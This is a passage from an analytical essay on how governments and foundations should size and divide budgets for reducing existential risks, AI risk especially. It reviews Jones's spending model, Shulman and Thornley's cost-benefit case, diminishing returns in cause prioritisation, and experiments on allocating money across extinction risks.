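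This calibration implies that a dollar is 800 times less effective in the larger population. That is hard to believe for technical research, because the cost of learning how to control an AI system barely depends on how many people the answer protects. If a dollar is equally effective in both populations, the larger one can buy far more safety for the same share of its income.

The number of future people affects the budget because Jones counts them relative to the living. In the version with as many future people as living ones, he values a future person's whole life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so survival becomes worth three times as much. The baseline budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, an elasticity of about 0.57. The average across simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of simulations in which spending nothing is best falls to 15 percent. The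 budget grows more slowly than the value at stake because the removable risk runs out and giving up another dollar hurts more as consumption shrinks.

### Ten years of payments for one year's cost

The baseline recommendation is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. An American who gave up 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year would pay about $88,000 over the decade. Their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at that value.

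The discrepancy appears to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model subtracts the loss of consumption as if it lasted one year, when people would be paying for ten. With all ten years included, even the first dollar spent returns only about 60 cents in the baseline case, so the best budget is zero. The same correction would raise the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero. It also means the rough 1.8 percent is a total for the decade, or about $34 billion a year for the United States.

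Governments may still have good reason to spend money on AI risk, because the baseline assumes that safety is very expensive. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk by 25 basis points costs about $1.2 trillion per basis point. That is about 60 times Cotra's estimate of $20 billion, the highest of those compared earlier. At $20 billion, each basis point would be worth 17 times its cost, even counting only the benefit to Americans. But those estimates are for much smaller budgets, and nobody knows how quickly the price would rise if a government spent hundreds of billions.

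Jones's curve also makes the first billion dollars almost no more effective than the thousandth. In practice, a government would presumably find some cheap and useful projects before it had to pay for expensive ones. It should keep spending until the next basis point of risk reduction costs about $340 billion, so the total budget depends on how quickly the cost rises to that level as spending grows.

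The smaller budgets that Jones has proposed are easier to defend on this basis. In his slides, he says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That would pay for itself if it removed about 0.3 basis points of risk. According to Stanford GSB, Jones now thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. To pay for itself, that spending would have to remove about 0.9 basis points of risk each year.

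### The case from American lives alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already have to do for major regulations. They consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Starting mostly from Ord's estimates, they put the risk at 17 percent over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

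Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume these would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount this benefit by 7 percent a year, as if all the costs came at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive in 2025.

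This calculation leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States. Other countries would benefit too, and if they contributed, the budget could cover measures that are too expensive for one country alone. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction. The United States should reject it if it has to pay alone, but a group of countries could share the cost so that each gained more than it paid.

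AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the proposed spending, and pandemic defences for most of the rest, so the total doesn't show that AI work alone passes the test. But on the same assumptions, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so the AI work would pay for itself if it reduced risk by about a sixth of a basis point.

Shulman and Thornley are longtermists, but they don't want governments to set budgets by the number of possible future people, because voters would not accept the result. If we count 10^14 future people, value them at Jones's rate and correct the cost, Jones's equations imply that the present generation should spend over 80 percent of its income on mitigation. Shulman and Thornley expect a budget based on cost-benefit analysis to achieve almost as much, because it would already fund the best projects and because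 projects can make each other less useful.

They illustrate the second point with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point of risk, and so would a detection network that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe. But if funders support both, the second project removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the risk. Similarly, better tests for dangerous AI behaviour could reduce risk by less if developers had already made that behaviour rare.

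Future people would still influence the budget through the citizens who care about them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for shelters that could help survivors rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on the shelters. That amount depends on how many living people would pay and how much, so it would not rise automatically if the expected number of future people went from 10^14 to 10^24.

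### Is $10 million the right value for large risks?

The studies behind the value of a statistical life usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies the result to a risk 100 times larger. Someone who can easily pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one, just as the swan commenter could not pay $1 million. Spreading the payments over many years makes them more affordable, and Jones's model treats each dollar given up as more painful than the last. But the model still undercounts the total sacrifice, for the reason just given.

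Shulman and Thornley stay closer to the evidence. The measures they propose would lower each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 and cost about $1,200 per person over ten years. Still, their conclusion is sensitive to how they value life. If they instead valued each year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit would be $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests whether Americans spend $10 million per life to prevent a shared disaster. She estimates that NASA's work on deflecting asteroids, for a generous total of $3 billion, cut the chance that an asteroid destroys the United States by 12 in a million over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that averts about 4,000 deaths in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. Her comparable benchmark from Jones is $7.5 million rather than $10 million, because people would have fewer years left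 to live by the end of the decade.

Americans may value avoiding extinction more than the low figure suggests. People often pay far less for something than it is worth to them, and the government may have found a cheap way to deflect asteroids. The $750,000 would measure what a life is worth to the government only if another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first, and the government had considered spending it and declined. Chevalier calls the calculation rough and acknowledges that it assumes constant returns. She suggests that the public may have trouble understanding small probabilities, in which case the low spending would be a mistake to correct.

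The asteroid case is better evidence about what governments are likely to do. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing, although an asteroid could hit them too. Chevalier expects a worse problem with AI, because some countries might rely on American safety research while racing ahead themselves. If so, the American government should doubt that its spending will reduce the risk as much as researchers promise.

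Both Chevalier and the economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, question whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. We can't tell from how much people would pay for their own safety. A parent might pay much more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children, but extinction would leave no one to grieve.

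### What would the money buy?

The assumption about effectiveness has weaker support than the figure for the value of life. Jones offers his 0.01 as a plausible minimum, and Lashkari's slides mark it with two question marks. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge collection of worlds that match what people know about this one, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000.

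They consider that a low bar and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, but this is a judgement not based on measurement. The measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points on their cautious assumptions, and at 0.025 points using the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimated reduction is fairly far off, but not if the measures barely work.

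A commenter in the forum thread *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (a factor of more than 1,000) asks what Jones assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter doubts that risk reduction is easy to buy, because many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the main cost of safety is the economic growth that people would give up, which no safety budget would include. Lashkari asks whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development. Jones doesn't settle on a method, and mentions several possibilities, including slower development, safety research and a focus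 on narrow uses such as medicine.

Jones also suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, to pay for safety research. Developers would then help pay to reduce the risk they create. The tax might also slow them down, which could reduce the risk even if the research achieved little.

### What a foundation can change

Suppose the foundation's $10 million is this year's payout from a $200 million endowment. Higher stakes don't enlarge the endowment, but the trustees can spend it faster.

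Suppose funders could spend another $10 million this year on AI grants that would save an expected 20,000 lives, or one for every $500. If they invested the money at 5 percent instead, they would have $16.3 million in ten years, enough to save about 3,300 people with bed nets at today's price. They should make the grants now, and keep drawing on the endowment until further AI grants would do no more good than keeping the money to spend later. The number of beneficiaries matters to this decision because it helps determine the cost per life, but only until the endowment is gone.

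If the foundation would spend the money on reducing extinction risk whether it spends now or later, the number of people at stake affects both options equally. The best timing then depends on when the danger comes and how investment returns compare with changes in what grants achieve. Suppose half of the total risk falls within the next five years, and a dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk whenever it is spent. A dollar invested for five years grows to $1.28 but can affect only half the risk, so it does about 64 percent as much good as a dollar spent now. If only a tenth of the risk falls in those years, waiting does about 15 percent more good than spending now.

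Jones's results support the same conclusion, although his percentages are too high. He recommends spending 16.9 percent of GDP a year if the danger arrives in 5 years but 10.2 percent if it arrives in 20, because society would have more years to pay.

Waiting also lets a foundation learn. Lashkari observes that information about a possible AI disaster will arrive while people are still deciding what to do. A foundation that has spent everything cannot respond if researchers discover a better way to control AI systems. But if it waits for certainty, its grants may come too late to help. A foundation could spend heavily now on work that takes years, such as training researchers, and keep a reserve for work that can start quickly.

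A foundation can also try to raise more money. When it counts the benefit, it should subtract any good the donors would have done with the money anyway. If it raises $5 million for grants that save a life for $500, it saves 10,000 people in expectation. If the donors would otherwise have bought bed nets and saved 1,000, the gain is 9,000, before the cost of fundraising. The foundation shouldn't expect donations to grow in proportion to the stakes, because the experiments on scope insensitivity suggest that donors will barely respond to a larger number of beneficiaries.

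Governments are a much larger source of money. Shulman and Thornley point out that most people would benefit from a safer world, but it is in few people's interest to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. People who are willing to do it anyway can draw attention to the risk and build public support for prevention. If the foundation spent $10 million on this and raised the chance of a new $10 billion government programme by more than 0.1 percentage points, it would move more money in expectation than it spent. Whether that does more good than direct grants depends on how well the government would use the money, and on what it would cut to pay for the programme.

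## Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget of $100 million to divide between two causes, and the stakes in the first are 100 times those in the second. It could be right to give the first cause everything, 100 times as much as the second, or only ten times as much, depending on how quickly further spending on each cause becomes less useful.

### Why the last dollar should do equal good everywhere

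Emily Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains how Open Philanthropy, where she was managing director, divides money between problems in global health. She compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with childhood cancer, which killed about 7,420 across all high-income countries. Drugs that prevent malaria cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year, far less than cancer treatment. A grantmaker would therefore fund the cheapest malaria work first, then more expensive malaria work, until another dollar would save no more children from malaria than from cancer. After that, it would fund both. Oehlsen notes that no existing foundation is rich enough to reach that point.

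If the last dollar for malaria does more good than the last dollar for cancer, the grantmaker can do more good by moving a dollar from cancer to malaria. Once the last dollar does equal good in both, moving money between them no longer helps. A cause should get nothing only if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

To turn this rule into amounts, suppose that once a cause has received x dollars, the next dollar does w × x^(−η) of good. The weight w stands for the stakes, which combine the number of people at risk with how much the first dollars would help them. The exponent η measures how fast returns diminish, and is not the same as the η in Jones's equation. Doubling the spending halves the good that the next dollar does if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

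At the best division, the next dollar does the same amount of good, λ, in both causes:

w₁x₁^(−η) = w₂x₂^(−η) = λ.

Solving for the spending gives x = (w/λ)^(1/η), so each cause should get an amount proportional to w^(1/η). The quantity λ is the funding bar, and it has to be at the level where the amounts add up to the budget. For the foundation with $100 million and stakes that differ 100-fold, the results are:

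| η | Effect of doubling the spending on what the next dollar achieves | Larger cause | Smaller cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $100 million | Nothing |
| 0.375 | Falls by 23% | Almost $100 million | About $460 |
| 1 | Falls by 50% | $99 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Falls by 75% | $91 million | $9 million |
| 3 | Falls by 87.5% | $82 million | $18 million |

With η at 2, the larger cause gets only ten times as much money, because ten times the spending cuts its returns by a factor of 100, and another dollar would then do no more good there than in the smaller cause. A funder whose spending rises less than proportionally with the number of beneficiaries may therefore still value every life equally. The scope elasticity of its spending is 1/η, or 0.5 here.

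Diminishing returns can't justify every response that barely changes with the number of beneficiaries, though. An elasticity of 0.02, as in the bird survey, would require an η of 50. Doubling the spending on a cause would then make the next dollar about a quadrillionth as useful.

An outsider also can't tell how much a funder values a cause from how much it spends. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and has made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). That is a ratio of roughly seven to one. If the foundation followed the formula and nobody else funded either field, the stakes in AI would be about 7 times as high as in biosecurity if η is 1, 49 times if it is 2, and twice if it is 0.375.

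### How fast returns diminish

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives η from how cost-effectiveness varies across the available grants. A field usually has a few excellent opportunities and many mediocre ones. Suppose grants with a cost-effectiveness of at least q can absorb a total amount of money, E, proportional to q^(−α). A funder that takes the best grants first will have spent E by the time it gets down to q. Cost-effectiveness at that point is proportional to E^(−1/α), so η = 1/α.

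Lowering the bar tenfold lets funders spend ten times as much if α is 1 (η = 1), but only about three times as much if α is 0.5 (η = 2). Returns diminish slowly in a field with many grants just below the best ones.

According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for the global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. For grants in general, it assumes logarithmic returns by default, which means an η of 1. The difference makes sense if a malaria programme can reach another million children at a similar cost, while researchers solve the easiest problems first and then move on to harder ones.

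The case for logarithmic returns comes from *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which applies it to research, lobbying and other fields made up of one-off problems. In one of the paper's examples, an area contains 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. After the first few dozen are solved, each doubling of total spending solves roughly another 14.

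In the comments on the forum post, Cotton-Barratt still finds this the natural way to think about research breakthroughs. But he acknowledges that returns could diminish differently for a funder, because there may be many opportunities to fund mediocre research, especially once people know that someone will pay for it. He adds that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may be about equally good. Returns would then barely diminish at first, and the funder should concentrate its money.

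For AI safety, η is a matter of judgement, and it greatly affects how much smaller causes receive. In the example, the smaller cause gets nine times as much when η is 2 as when η is 1. A funder unsure of η should therefore watch what its latest grants achieve. If it is turning down AI proposals nearly as good as the ones it accepts, returns are diminishing slowly and it should move money to AI from elsewhere.

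Money from other funders counts too, because x is all the money a cause has received. Suppose others have already spent $10 million on each of the two causes. With the foundation's $100 million, the total is $120 million. With η at 2, the best division of that total is about $109 million to $11 million, so the foundation should give the smaller cause only $900,000 instead of $9 million.

But if others have already spent $1 billion on the larger cause and nothing on the smaller one, the best division of total spending is $1 billion to $100 million. The foundation should then give its entire budget to the smaller cause, even though its stakes are a hundredth as high.

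Some differences in cost-effectiveness are too large for diminishing returns to offset. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* discusses an Open Philanthropy estimate implying that campaigns to free hens from cages did 1,000 times as much good per dollar as a project on criminal justice reform. The next dollar for hens would have to become 1,000 times less useful before criminal justice deserved any money. Spending on hens would have to rise 1,000-fold if η is 1, and about 32-fold even if η is 2. If a funder takes such an estimate literally, diminishing returns alone can't justify funding both causes. The funder would need another reason, such as doubt about the estimate or a decision to divide money between ethical outlooks.

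Returns can also rise before they fall. The economist Catherine Bobtcheff and her co-authors study how to divide money between projects of this kind, such as vaccination campaigns, which become much more useful as a community approaches herd immunity. An AI research institute could be similar if it needs $60 million to hire a team and buy enough computing power to do anything useful. Given two such institutes and $100 million, a funder that gave each $50 million would achieve nothing, even though the marginal returns would be equal, at zero. *Concave and convex altruism* recommends funding whatever has the best marginal return until another option beats it, but this assumes that returns diminish. Where they don't, a funder should compare whole plans for dividing the budget.

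In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the foundation's old approach as moving money between funds until another dollar did about equal good in each. He still endorses the reasoning, but wants to give more attention to ambitious projects. His reason is that many of the foundation's best grants were far above its funding bar, and existed only because its staff had first recruited a founder or helped to create the organisation.

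Staff time is also scarce, which can favour larger grants. Suppose a $1 million grant would do 20 percent more good than the same sum spent at the funding bar, and a $20 million grant would do 10 percent more. If each takes a month to investigate and there is time for only one, the larger grant is better, because it adds as much good as an extra $2 million spent at the bar, compared with $200,000 for the smaller grant.

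### Why a limited budget doesn't excuse a flat price

So far the question has been how much a whole cause should get. A funder considering a single proposal faces a different one, which is the most it should pay. If the proposal is small relative to the budget, paying for it hardly changes what the rest of the money can do, so the funding bar stays where it is. The funder should accept if N × Δp/c is at least λ, where N is the number of people at stake, Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster from the whole grant, and c is its cost. The maximum price is therefore

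c = N × Δp/λ.

The maximum price a funder should pay for a proposal is proportional to N, the number of people it protects, whatever the value of η. If one proposal protects ten times as many people as another, and protects them equally well, the funder should be willing to pay up to ten times as much for it.

The price rises more slowly only when a proposal would take up much of the budget, because the funder then has to give up grants that are better than its marginal one. Suppose the foundation's last dollar saves lives at $5,000 each, and the returns on its other grants are logarithmic. If B is the budget and L is the number of lives that the proposal saves in expectation, the maximum price works out as

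c = B × (1 − e^(−5,000L/B)).

| Lives saved in expectation | Price at $5,000 per life | Maximum price with a $100 million budget | Elasticity compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1 million | $995,000 | |
| 2,000 | $10 million | $9.5 million | 0.98 |
| 20,000 | $100 million | $63 million | 0.82 |
| 200,000 | $1 billion | Almost $100 million | 0.20 |

For proposals that cost up to a tenth of the budget, the maximum price stays within about 5 percent of strict proportionality. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, the $160 million it recently approved for a new research organisation called Resolution, is at most about a sixth of what it expects to commit to AI safety this year. On the assumptions in the table, the maximum price for even a grant of that relative size should be only about 8 percent below the proportional one.

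A limited budget can therefore explain why a funder gives one cause only ten times as much as another with a hundredth as much at stake, but not why it would offer similar sums for two small grants when one protects 100 times as many people. The officials in Toma and Bell's study, whose answers had an elasticity of 0.33, were naming the most they would pay rather than dividing a budget. On the same assumptions, a shortage of money would explain their answers only if the programmes took up about 85 percent of their departments' budgets.

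### Worth more than it should cost

The maximum price can also be far below what a benefit is worth. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere writes that he once estimated good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him, because they improved his mental health and made him more productive. He would pay $6,000 if he had no other choice. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would waste at least $5,500, even though he would still be better off than without them.

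Sempere distinguishes three questions people may be asking when they put a price on existential risk: what the lives are worth, what it would cost to save as many lives in some other way, and how cheaply they can buy the same reduction in risk. The answers differ greatly for one basis point of extinction risk, counting only people now alive.

| Question | Price per life | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
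| What are the lives worth, at $50,000 to $100,000 per year for 40 years? | $2 million to $4 million | $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion |
| What would it cost to save as many lives with bed nets? | $5,000 | $4 billion |
| What would the cheapest available work on extinction risk cost, if it cost $100 million per basis point? | $125 | $100 million |

A funder needs the second price to choose between bed nets and extinction research, and the third once it has decided to reduce extinction risk. Sempere suspects that people often confuse these questions and so put too high a price on projects meant to help future generations. A project that reduces extinction risk at $2 billion per basis point would be a better use of money than bed nets, but funding it would be a mistake while another team could achieve the same reduction for $100 million.

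A contributor to Linch's forum discussion *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* imagines a plan that would cost $100 trillion and be guaranteed to solve AI risk. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10 percent, the plan would save 800 million living people in expectation, at $125,000 each. That is far less than the $10 million at which American agencies value a life, but 25 times the cost of saving someone with bed nets. The contributor thinks the plan would be worth researching but not a good use of the effective altruism movement's money.

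Oehlsen describes the same gap in Open Philanthropy's global health grants. The foundation values a year of healthy life at $100,000. In 2021 it explained how it had settled on a bar of 1,000, which means that each dollar it spends should do at least $1,000 worth of good. At that bar, it would pay at most $100 for a healthy year. By 2025, when it published *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, the bar was about 2,000, and the most it would pay had fallen to $50. This was because the foundation had raised its bar, not because it cared less about health. It announced in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* that it had reduced its yearly funding for GiveWell's charities.

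Counting future people makes the confusion worse. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, from SoGive, starts with a price of £5,000 per life. At that price, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth £4 billion if only living people count, and £2.5 × 10^55 under the largest estimate of the number of future people. SoGive puts all the money in the world at between £10^13 and £10^14.

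The second price is more than anyone could pay, and no one should want to pay it, because it ignores what else the money could do. A funder that counts 10^51 future people can find that every decent grant for reducing extinction risk does more good than bed nets, but it can't use that number to choose between those grants.

### When the number of people cancels out

Two grants that reduce the same extinction risk by Δp₁ and Δp₂ save N × Δp₁ and N × Δp₂ lives in expectation, where N is the number of lives at stake, so N cancels when a funder compares them. N also doesn't affect how the funder should divide a fixed budget among such grants, because doubling it doubles both the expected lives saved per dollar in every grant and the cutoff for funding.

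The number matters again as soon as some of the money could go to a smaller catastrophe. Suppose a foundation divides $100 million between technical AI research, policy work and defences against the attack that could kill a million people. The first two reduce extinction risk, and the first dollars for technical research remove twice as much of it as the first dollars for policy work. The first dollars for the defences lower the probability of the attack by 4,000 times as much as policy work lowers the probability of extinction. If η is 1 for all three, the best division is:

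| Whom the foundation counts | Technical research | Policy work | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | $57 million | $29 million | $14 million |
| 10^14 people, including future generations | $67 million | $33 million | About $1,300 |

Technical research gets twice as much as policy work in both rows. The defences fall from a seventh of the budget to almost nothing, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while the population would recover from the attack. If the population never recovered, as in some of Alexandrie and Eden's models, the stakes in both disasters would grow with the number of future people, and that number would again cancel out of the comparison.

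The ranking of two grants for reducing extinction risk can also depend on how many people are counted if one of the grants has other benefits. Suppose grant A lowers extinction risk by 0.01 basis points. Grant B costs the same and lowers it by 0.008 basis points, but also lowers the probability of the million-death attack by half a percentage point. Counting only living people, A saves 8,000 lives in expectation and B saves 11,400, of which 5,000 come from preventing the attack. Counting 10^14 people, A saves 100 million and B about 80 million. A foundation whose staff disagree about future generations can therefore compare most extinction grants without resolving that disagreement, but not these two.

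### Dividing money among several existential risks

Even when every grant is meant to prevent extinction, people struggle to divide the money well. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three disasters, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of avoiding each one. The number of people at stake is not a factor in the problem.

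Because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, a small gain against the deadlier risk can be worth more than a much larger gain against the other. Protection against one disaster does little good if another will probably kill everyone. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, raising the first chance to 9 percent makes the overall chance of survival 3.6 percent, while raising the second to 80 percent makes it 3.2 percent.

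To find the best division, let s be the chance of surviving a risk without further spending, a the increase in that chance if the whole budget went to that risk, and v the fraction of the budget it gets. The chance of surviving the risk is then s + av. Another dollar raises the overall chance of survival by a proportion that depends on a/(s + av). Under the equal-margins rule, this value must be the same for every risk that gets money, and so must its inverse, (s + av)/a. Elga and colleagues call this inverse "complacency", because a high value means there is less reason to spend on that risk. The funder should start with the risk that has the lowest complacency and begin funding the next one when the first risk's complacency has risen to the same level.

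Suppose humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 50 percent chance of surviving another, and spending the whole $100 million on either risk would add 40 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The starting ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 0.75 and 1.25. The best division gives $75 million to the first risk and $25 million to the second, which raises each chance to 60 percent and the chance of surviving both to 36 percent. An even split would give a 35 percent chance of surviving both, and spending nothing would leave it at 15 percent.

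In the first experiment, 783 participants who passed an attention check each solved six problems from a set of 120. They divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets all the money, to about 1.10, when all three get equal shares. The best answers averaged 0.83, and the participants' averages came to 1.03.

Participants tended to give more to risks that money could reduce more, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb to the participants' answers and to the best answers. The weight on how far money could reduce a risk was 2.39 for participants and 2.98 for the best answers, while the weight on the chance of survival was 0.97 for participants and 3.63 for the best answers. The answers also didn't fit the theory that participants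 had added the chances when they should have multiplied them, because participants who did that would have put everything on the risk that money could reduce most.

A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the poor answers. One group of 797 saw the effect of spending as a rise in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group, of 492, also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which left them little arithmetic to do. Neither change improved the answers. The multiplying factor may even have confused people. Of the 1,203 people recruited for that version, 59 percent failed the attention check and were excluded from the analysis, compared with about 34 percent for the other wordings.

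The participants were members of the public, and the problems assumed that returns don't diminish until the money runs out. With diminishing returns, a more even division would sometimes be right, so some participants may have been applying a habit that works well elsewhere. Their answers were still wrong here, because the problems explicitly stated the effect of the money.

The size of the risks is a more important limitation for real funders. In a forum discussion with Elga, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the disasters in the paper's illustration have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves humanity less than a 0.1 percent chance of survival. If every risk is 10 percent or lower, the total reduction is close to the sum of the separate reductions, and a funder can compare cost per basis point of risk reduction. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If humanity has a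 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth 10 percent more than the same improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80 percent, the improvement is worth about 24 percent more.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent can therefore mostly ignore the way survival chances multiply, since published prices per basis point of risk reduction differ by a factor of thousands. Someone who puts it at 90 percent can't ignore it, because if the chance of surviving pandemics is 99 percent, a basis point off the risk from AI is worth almost ten times as much as one off the risk from pandemics.

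In the experiment behind *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants spent too much on reducing small risks and too little on reducing large ones. They played 100 rounds for real money, with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance in each round of losing everything they had earned and being unable to earn more. Each £0.02 they invested halved the risk in that round, so the first £0.02 removed 5 percentage points from a 10 percent risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5 percent risk. Participants lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy.

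Elga and colleagues suggest that decision makers compare complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. A foundation's staff could draw up three or four such plans and calculate each one's total effect, so decision makers wouldn't have to do the multiplication themselves. The staff would still need to estimate how much each project reduces the risk it targets, whereas the study's participants received those numbers.

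## How cause prioritisation models use the number of beneficiaries

Formal models can help funders compare causes as different as malaria, farm animals and AI. Most of these models use the number of beneficiaries as a multiplier, but the way people turn the results into scores or grants can remove nearly all of that number's influence.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement have usually begun by judging each cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness, as Rethink Priorities explained in May 2026 when it launched a fund that compares giving opportunities across causes. Each of the three is a ratio:

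- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out.

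Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 10 percent and funders already spend $1 billion on reducing it. Solving 1 percent of the problem would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million living people in expectation. If increasing spending by 1 percent, or $10 million, solves 0.01 percent of the problem, it saves 80,000 people in expectation, at a cost of $125 per life.

The number of beneficiaries affects only importance, which rises in proportion to it. If a funder counts 10^14 people instead of 8 billion, importance and the good done per dollar both rise by a factor of 12,500. Neglectedness already accounts for diminishing returns. If funders spent $2 billion instead of $1 billion, a 1 percent increase would cost $20 million instead of $10 million, so with the same tractability each dollar would do half as much good. These are logarithmic returns, so a funder who uses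 this ratio should not mark the cause down again for being crowded.

People rarely have figures for all three ratios, so they often use scores instead. On a logarithmic scale, each extra point might stand for a factor of ten. The funder then has to add the scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Suppose extinction and the million-death attack are equally likely and equally neglected, but defences against the attack are 100 times as tractable. Extinction research scores 3.9 points more for importance and 2 points less for tractability. Its total is therefore 1.9 points higher, so it does about 80 times as much good per dollar.

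The totals are calculated correctly but are easy to misread. If they are 11.9 and 10, the two causes look almost equally good, and a funder who divided money in proportion to the scores would give extinction research only 54 percent of it.

A rubric, where staff rate each factor from 1 to 5 and add the ratings, can cause larger errors. Extinction research might get 5 for importance, 2 for tractability and 3 for neglectedness, while the defences get 4, 4 and 3. The defences then score 11 and extinction research 10, although the defences do an eightieth as much good per dollar. The rubric reduces an 8,000-fold difference in deaths to one point of importance. If staff treat a 5 as 25 percent better than a 4, their scope elasticity is about 0.025, nearly as low as in the bird survey.

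*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* advises against scoring rubrics because an intervention with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable. It names Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship as organisations that have used such rubrics. A funder who finds scores convenient can avoid most of the problem by converting them back into lives per dollar before comparing grants.

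### A model that stops counting in 3023

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each input. The model draws a value from each range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times.

For an existential risk project, the inputs include the proportion by which the project would cut the yearly risk, the chance that it would backfire, and the yearly risk of extinction in each future era. In the model, the project affects the risk for a few decades at most. Each run randomly determines whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. Most runs show no benefit, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop it, but a few show an enormous gain or loss.

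By default, the model counts no effects after the year 3023 and assumes that the population until then is limited to what the Earth can support. At ten billion lives per century, that allows at most 100 billion future lives. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would then save up to about 10 million of them, roughly 12 times the figure for people now alive but a thousandth of the figure for 10^14 people.

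The cut-off removes a larger share of the expected future when extinction risk in later centuries is lower. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the cut-off reduces the value of the expected future from four centuries of human life to about 3.6, so it matters little to someone who shares Thorstad's expectation of lasting danger. For someone who expects lasting safety, with a risk of 0.1 percent per century, it reduces that value from 999 centuries to about 10, a loss of 99 percent.

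If users move the cut-off further into the future, the model assumes that humanity will eventually settle other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. The settled region is a sphere, so the population grows with the cube of the time since the expansion began, and the total number of years lived grows with the fourth power. An expansion that lasts ten times as long therefore contains 10,000 times as many years of life, and one that is twice as fast contains eight times as many.

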